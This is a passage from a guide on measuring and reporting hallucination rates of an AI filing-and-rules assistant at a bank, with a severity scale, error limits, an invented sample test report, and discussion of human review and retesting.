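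The risk team needs to know whether the questions are a random sample of what staff ask or were written to provoke errors. The tester should report the dates of the questions, filings and rules, the number of separate filings, and whether developers saw any of the questions while adjusting the system.

The report should start with counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. For questions about rules, the tester should also count answers that are true but leave out something required. The report should then break down the hallucinations by type of error and give a 95% interval for each rate.

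If a detector or judge graded the answers, the report should give its miss rate and false-alarm rate next to the results and note whether the tester has corrected for them. If people graded the answers, the report should state how often two graders disagreed.

Each hallucination needs a severity level. The report should quote the worst errors in full, along with the correct answers, because a risk team can judge a false statement about an audit duty more easily than a percentage. The examples should be chosen by severity because a developer who chooses them freely may prefer errors that look harmless or are already fixed.

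Finally, the report should list the limits of the test and the events that would require retesting. Each limit should be specific enough for the risk team to act on, such as "The test included no questions in German" rather than "Results may vary."

### Severity levels and limits

A severity scale ranks errors by their possible consequences. The scale below is an invented example that a bank would have to adapt to its own work. Each percentage applies to errors at that level or worse.

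| Level | Possible consequence | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | No decision changes | The margin is 18.1% instead of 18.0% | None |
| Moderate | Internal work is wrong, but the bank can correct it cheaply | An internal note gives the 2024 margin for 2025 | 5% of answers |
| Serious | A client or the bank loses money | Norhaven pays for monthly audits that no rule requires | 2% of answers |
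| Critical | A firm breaks a rule or causes harm that it can't undo | Norhaven relies on an invented exemption and holds too little capital | None allowed on questions aimed at such errors |

The severity of an error can depend on how the answer is used. The 2024 margin error is moderate in an internal note but could be serious in a document for investors. The OCC framework uses similar reasoning. In its example, a simple program allowed to start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

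A bank can derive a limit on the serious error rate from the number of uncaught errors it will accept. Suppose staff ask 2,000 questions a year about rules, and compliance officers catch three quarters of the serious errors before anyone acts on them. If the bank will accept ten uncaught serious errors a year, the limit is 10 / (2,000 × 0.25), or 2% of answers. The figure of ten is a matter of judgment, and the person accountable for the model's use should agree to it in writing. The bank should set its limits before the test so that nobody can fit them to the results.

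The risk team should compare the limit with the whole confidence interval as well as with the measured rate. Suppose the limit is 2% and a test of 400 answers finds five serious errors. The measured rate is 1.25%, but the interval runs from 0.5% to 2.9%, so the true rate may be above the limit. The bank could test a fixed number of new questions, or allow a small pilot in which an expert reviews every answer. For the whole interval to be below 2%, the system can make at most two serious errors in 400 answers, which puts the top of the interval at 1.8%.

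### A sample report

The following one-page report is invented, as are the system and all its results.

**Test report: FilingDesk 3.2, October 2026**

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Fixed model version of September 1, 2026, prompt 14, search of company filings and the capital rulebook |
| Proposed use A | Analysts look up figures in company accounts for internal notes (90% of staff questions) |
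| Proposed use B | Compliance staff ask what the capital rule requires (10% of staff questions) |
| Questions | 400 per use, drawn at random from questions staff asked between June and August 2026, with no two on the same filing or provision |
| Grading | Two experts labelled every answer and disagreed on 31 of 800; a third expert decided those |
| Average hallucination rate | 1.5% of answers, weighted by use (95% interval 0.9% to 2.9%) |

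| Result | A: accounts | B: rules |
|---|---|---|
| Right and complete | 376 | 332 |
| True but incomplete | 2 | 20 |
| Abstained | 18 | 24 |
| Hallucinated | 4, or 1.0% (0.4% to 2.5%) | 24, or 6.0% (4.1% to 8.8%) |
| – wrong figure or period, moderate | 4, or 1.0% (0.4% to 2.5%) | 0 (0% to 1.0%) |
| – wrong citation, moderate | 0 (0% to 1.0%) | 8, or 2.0% (1.0% to 3.9%) |
| – invented obligation, serious | 0 (0% to 1.0%) | 16, or 4.0% (2.5% to 6.4%) |
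| Critical errors on 50 targeted questions | 0 | 2 |

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Judge proposed for monitoring | Missed 7 of the 28 hallucinations (25%), including 6 of the 16 invented obligations; wrongly flagged 23 of the other 772 answers (3%) |
| Worst error, use A | Gave Norhaven's 2025 margin as 15%; the correct figure is 18% |
| Worst error, use B | Stated that small firms are exempt from the minimum capital; the rule contains no such exemption |
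| Limits of the test | English questions only, no follow-up questions, no rules other than the capital rule |
| Retest | After any change to the model, prompt, search tool or capital rule, and by October 2027 |
| Recommendation | Approve A with monthly checks. Reject B, but allow compliance staff to use the search tool alone |

The average is low, at 1.5% (0.9 × 1.0% + 0.1 × 6.0%), because nine out of ten staff questions are about accounts, where the system rarely makes errors. If the bank's only rule were that the average must be below 3%, both uses would pass, since even the top of the interval is 2.9%.

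Use B fails every limit that applies to it. Invented obligations alone appear in 4% of its answers, and even the lower end of the interval, 2.5%, is above the 2% limit for serious errors. At 2,000 questions a year, the bank would expect about 80 such answers. If compliance officers caught three quarters of them, about 20 would go undetected, twice the number the bank will accept. The system also invented two exemptions in its answers to the targeted questions, which is enough for a rejection under the scale above.

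More testing is unlikely to change that decision. The developers would have to change the system and test it on new questions. Until then, the search tool can show compliance staff the text of the relevant provisions without writing an explanation. Staff would then not see duties invented by the model, although the search may still miss a provision.

Use A meets its limits. The upper end of the interval is 2.5% for all hallucinations and 1.0% for serious ones. The approval covers only internal notes, because the same four errors might be serious in material for clients.

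The judge's overall miss rate was 25%, but it missed 38% of the invented obligations. The bank therefore couldn't make use B safe by having this judge check the system's answers before they reach the compliance staff.

### Should the report have a single headline score?

A board that oversees dozens of systems can't study every table, and a single score per system makes it easier to see which are getting worse. A single score also makes it harder for developers to pick a flattering result, because if a report has 12 rates and no agreed main figure, someone who wants the system approved can quote the best one.

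If a bank rejects any system that fails even one limit, each added limit makes it more likely to reject a sound system by chance. For example, if a sound system has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent limits through bad luck, its chance of failing at least one is about 40%.

The main objection is that the score can improve while a dangerous use gets worse. If a new version of FilingDesk halved its error rate on accounts to 0.5% but raised its error rate on rules from 6% to 9%, the average would fall from 1.5% to 1.35%. The board would see an improvement, even though one in 11 answers about rules would now contain a hallucination.

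Weighting errors by severity, for example by counting a serious error as ten moderate ones, would only partly solve this. The score would reflect invented obligations, but it would depend on the chosen weight, and a reader who sees only a total of 20 couldn't tell whether it means 20 wrong figures in internal notes or two clients who lost money. Some harms also shouldn't offset one another. For example, getting more margins right doesn't make up for an invented exemption from a capital rule.

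A reasonable compromise is to use the average to track a system over time and to base approval on two or three limits agreed in advance for each use. The OCC mentions both average performance and rare harmful events, which is consistent with this approach.

### Can a bank rely on human review?

Banks often respond to a high error rate by having a person check the answers. The OCC framework distinguishes a "human in the loop", who reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it, from a "human on the loop", who monitors the system and can step in. The OCC itself kept a human in the loop when it used AI to help prepare the framework, which a person then reviewed, edited and approved.

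Human review is easiest to justify where errors would be serious and are easy to check. An analyst can open Norhaven's annual report and recalculate the margin in a minute or two. A reviewer may also notice that a question was ambiguous or that the client's circumstances are unusual, which an automatic check would probably miss. Review also lets a bank start using a system with a moderate error rate while it collects better evidence.

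Review is much less effective for invented obligations, because confirming that an obligation doesn't exist can take longer than answering the question without the system. A busy compliance officer may instead see that the citation points to a real article on roughly the right subject and approve the answer. The Deloitte report with invented references went through the firm's own checks before publication.

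Reviewers may also become less careful as a system improves. At an error rate of 1%, a reviewer who reads 20 answers a day will see about one error a week. After a few weeks of correct answers, it is tempting to approve the next one without opening the source.

Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, had questioned human review as a way to govern AI. The executives suggested that keeping overall accountability was more important.

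A reviewer who checks answers at the end of the process usually has no power to change the system. A senior manager who is accountable for the results can pay for better tests or withdraw the system, and has a reason to do so. But accountability mostly works after the fact, while a careful reviewer might stop a false answer before it reaches a client. A bank therefore needs an accountable owner for every use, and should add review where it can show that the reviewers catch errors.

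A firm can measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting errors in the answers they receive and removing them before anyone acts on them. Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 40 planted errors. The catch rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 86%. In the earlier calculation, a catch rate of 75% led to a limit of 2% for serious errors. If the true rate is only 60%, the limit falls to 1.25%, and if it is 50%, the limit falls to 1%. With a 1% limit, a system tested on 400 questions would pass only if it made no serious errors.

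The report should give the reviewers' catch rate, the time they have for each answer and what they must check. Shaw (2026), in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks*, writes that few firms have adopted clear policies on human oversight of AI.

### When to test again

An approval applies only to the system and use that the bank tested. The 2011 American guidance called for a review of every model at least once a year, but the 2026 guidance sets no interval. A fixed review date is still a useful backstop, although a language model can change long before it. The OCC framework suggests that banks reassess a use after a material change, so the test report should specify which changes count as material.

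| Event | What to test |
|---|---|
| The provider updates the model, or the bank changes the prompt, settings or search tool | Every approved use, with some new questions |
| The capital rule changes | Questions that rely on the amended articles, plus new ones dated after the change |
| A new group of staff starts using the system | A random sample of that group's questions |
| Staff want to send answers to clients | The same errors with new severity levels, plus targeted questions |
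| Someone finds a critical error in daily use | Questions similar to the one that failed, with the use suspended until the results are in |

A provider may update the model behind a product name without changing the name, so the bank should ask for a fixed version where one is available. It can also rerun a small set of questions every week and investigate any sudden change in the answers.

Regular sampling can reveal problems that develop without an obvious event, for example when staff begin to ask harder questions. For use A, experts could check 100 random answers a month and order a full retest if four or more contain a hallucination. If the true rate stays at 1%, the chance of an unnecessary retest is only about 2% a month. If the rate rises to 5%, the chance of a retest in the first month is 74%. If it rises only to 2%, double the rate in the report, the chance is about 14% a month,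 so the bank should also add up the results over several months.
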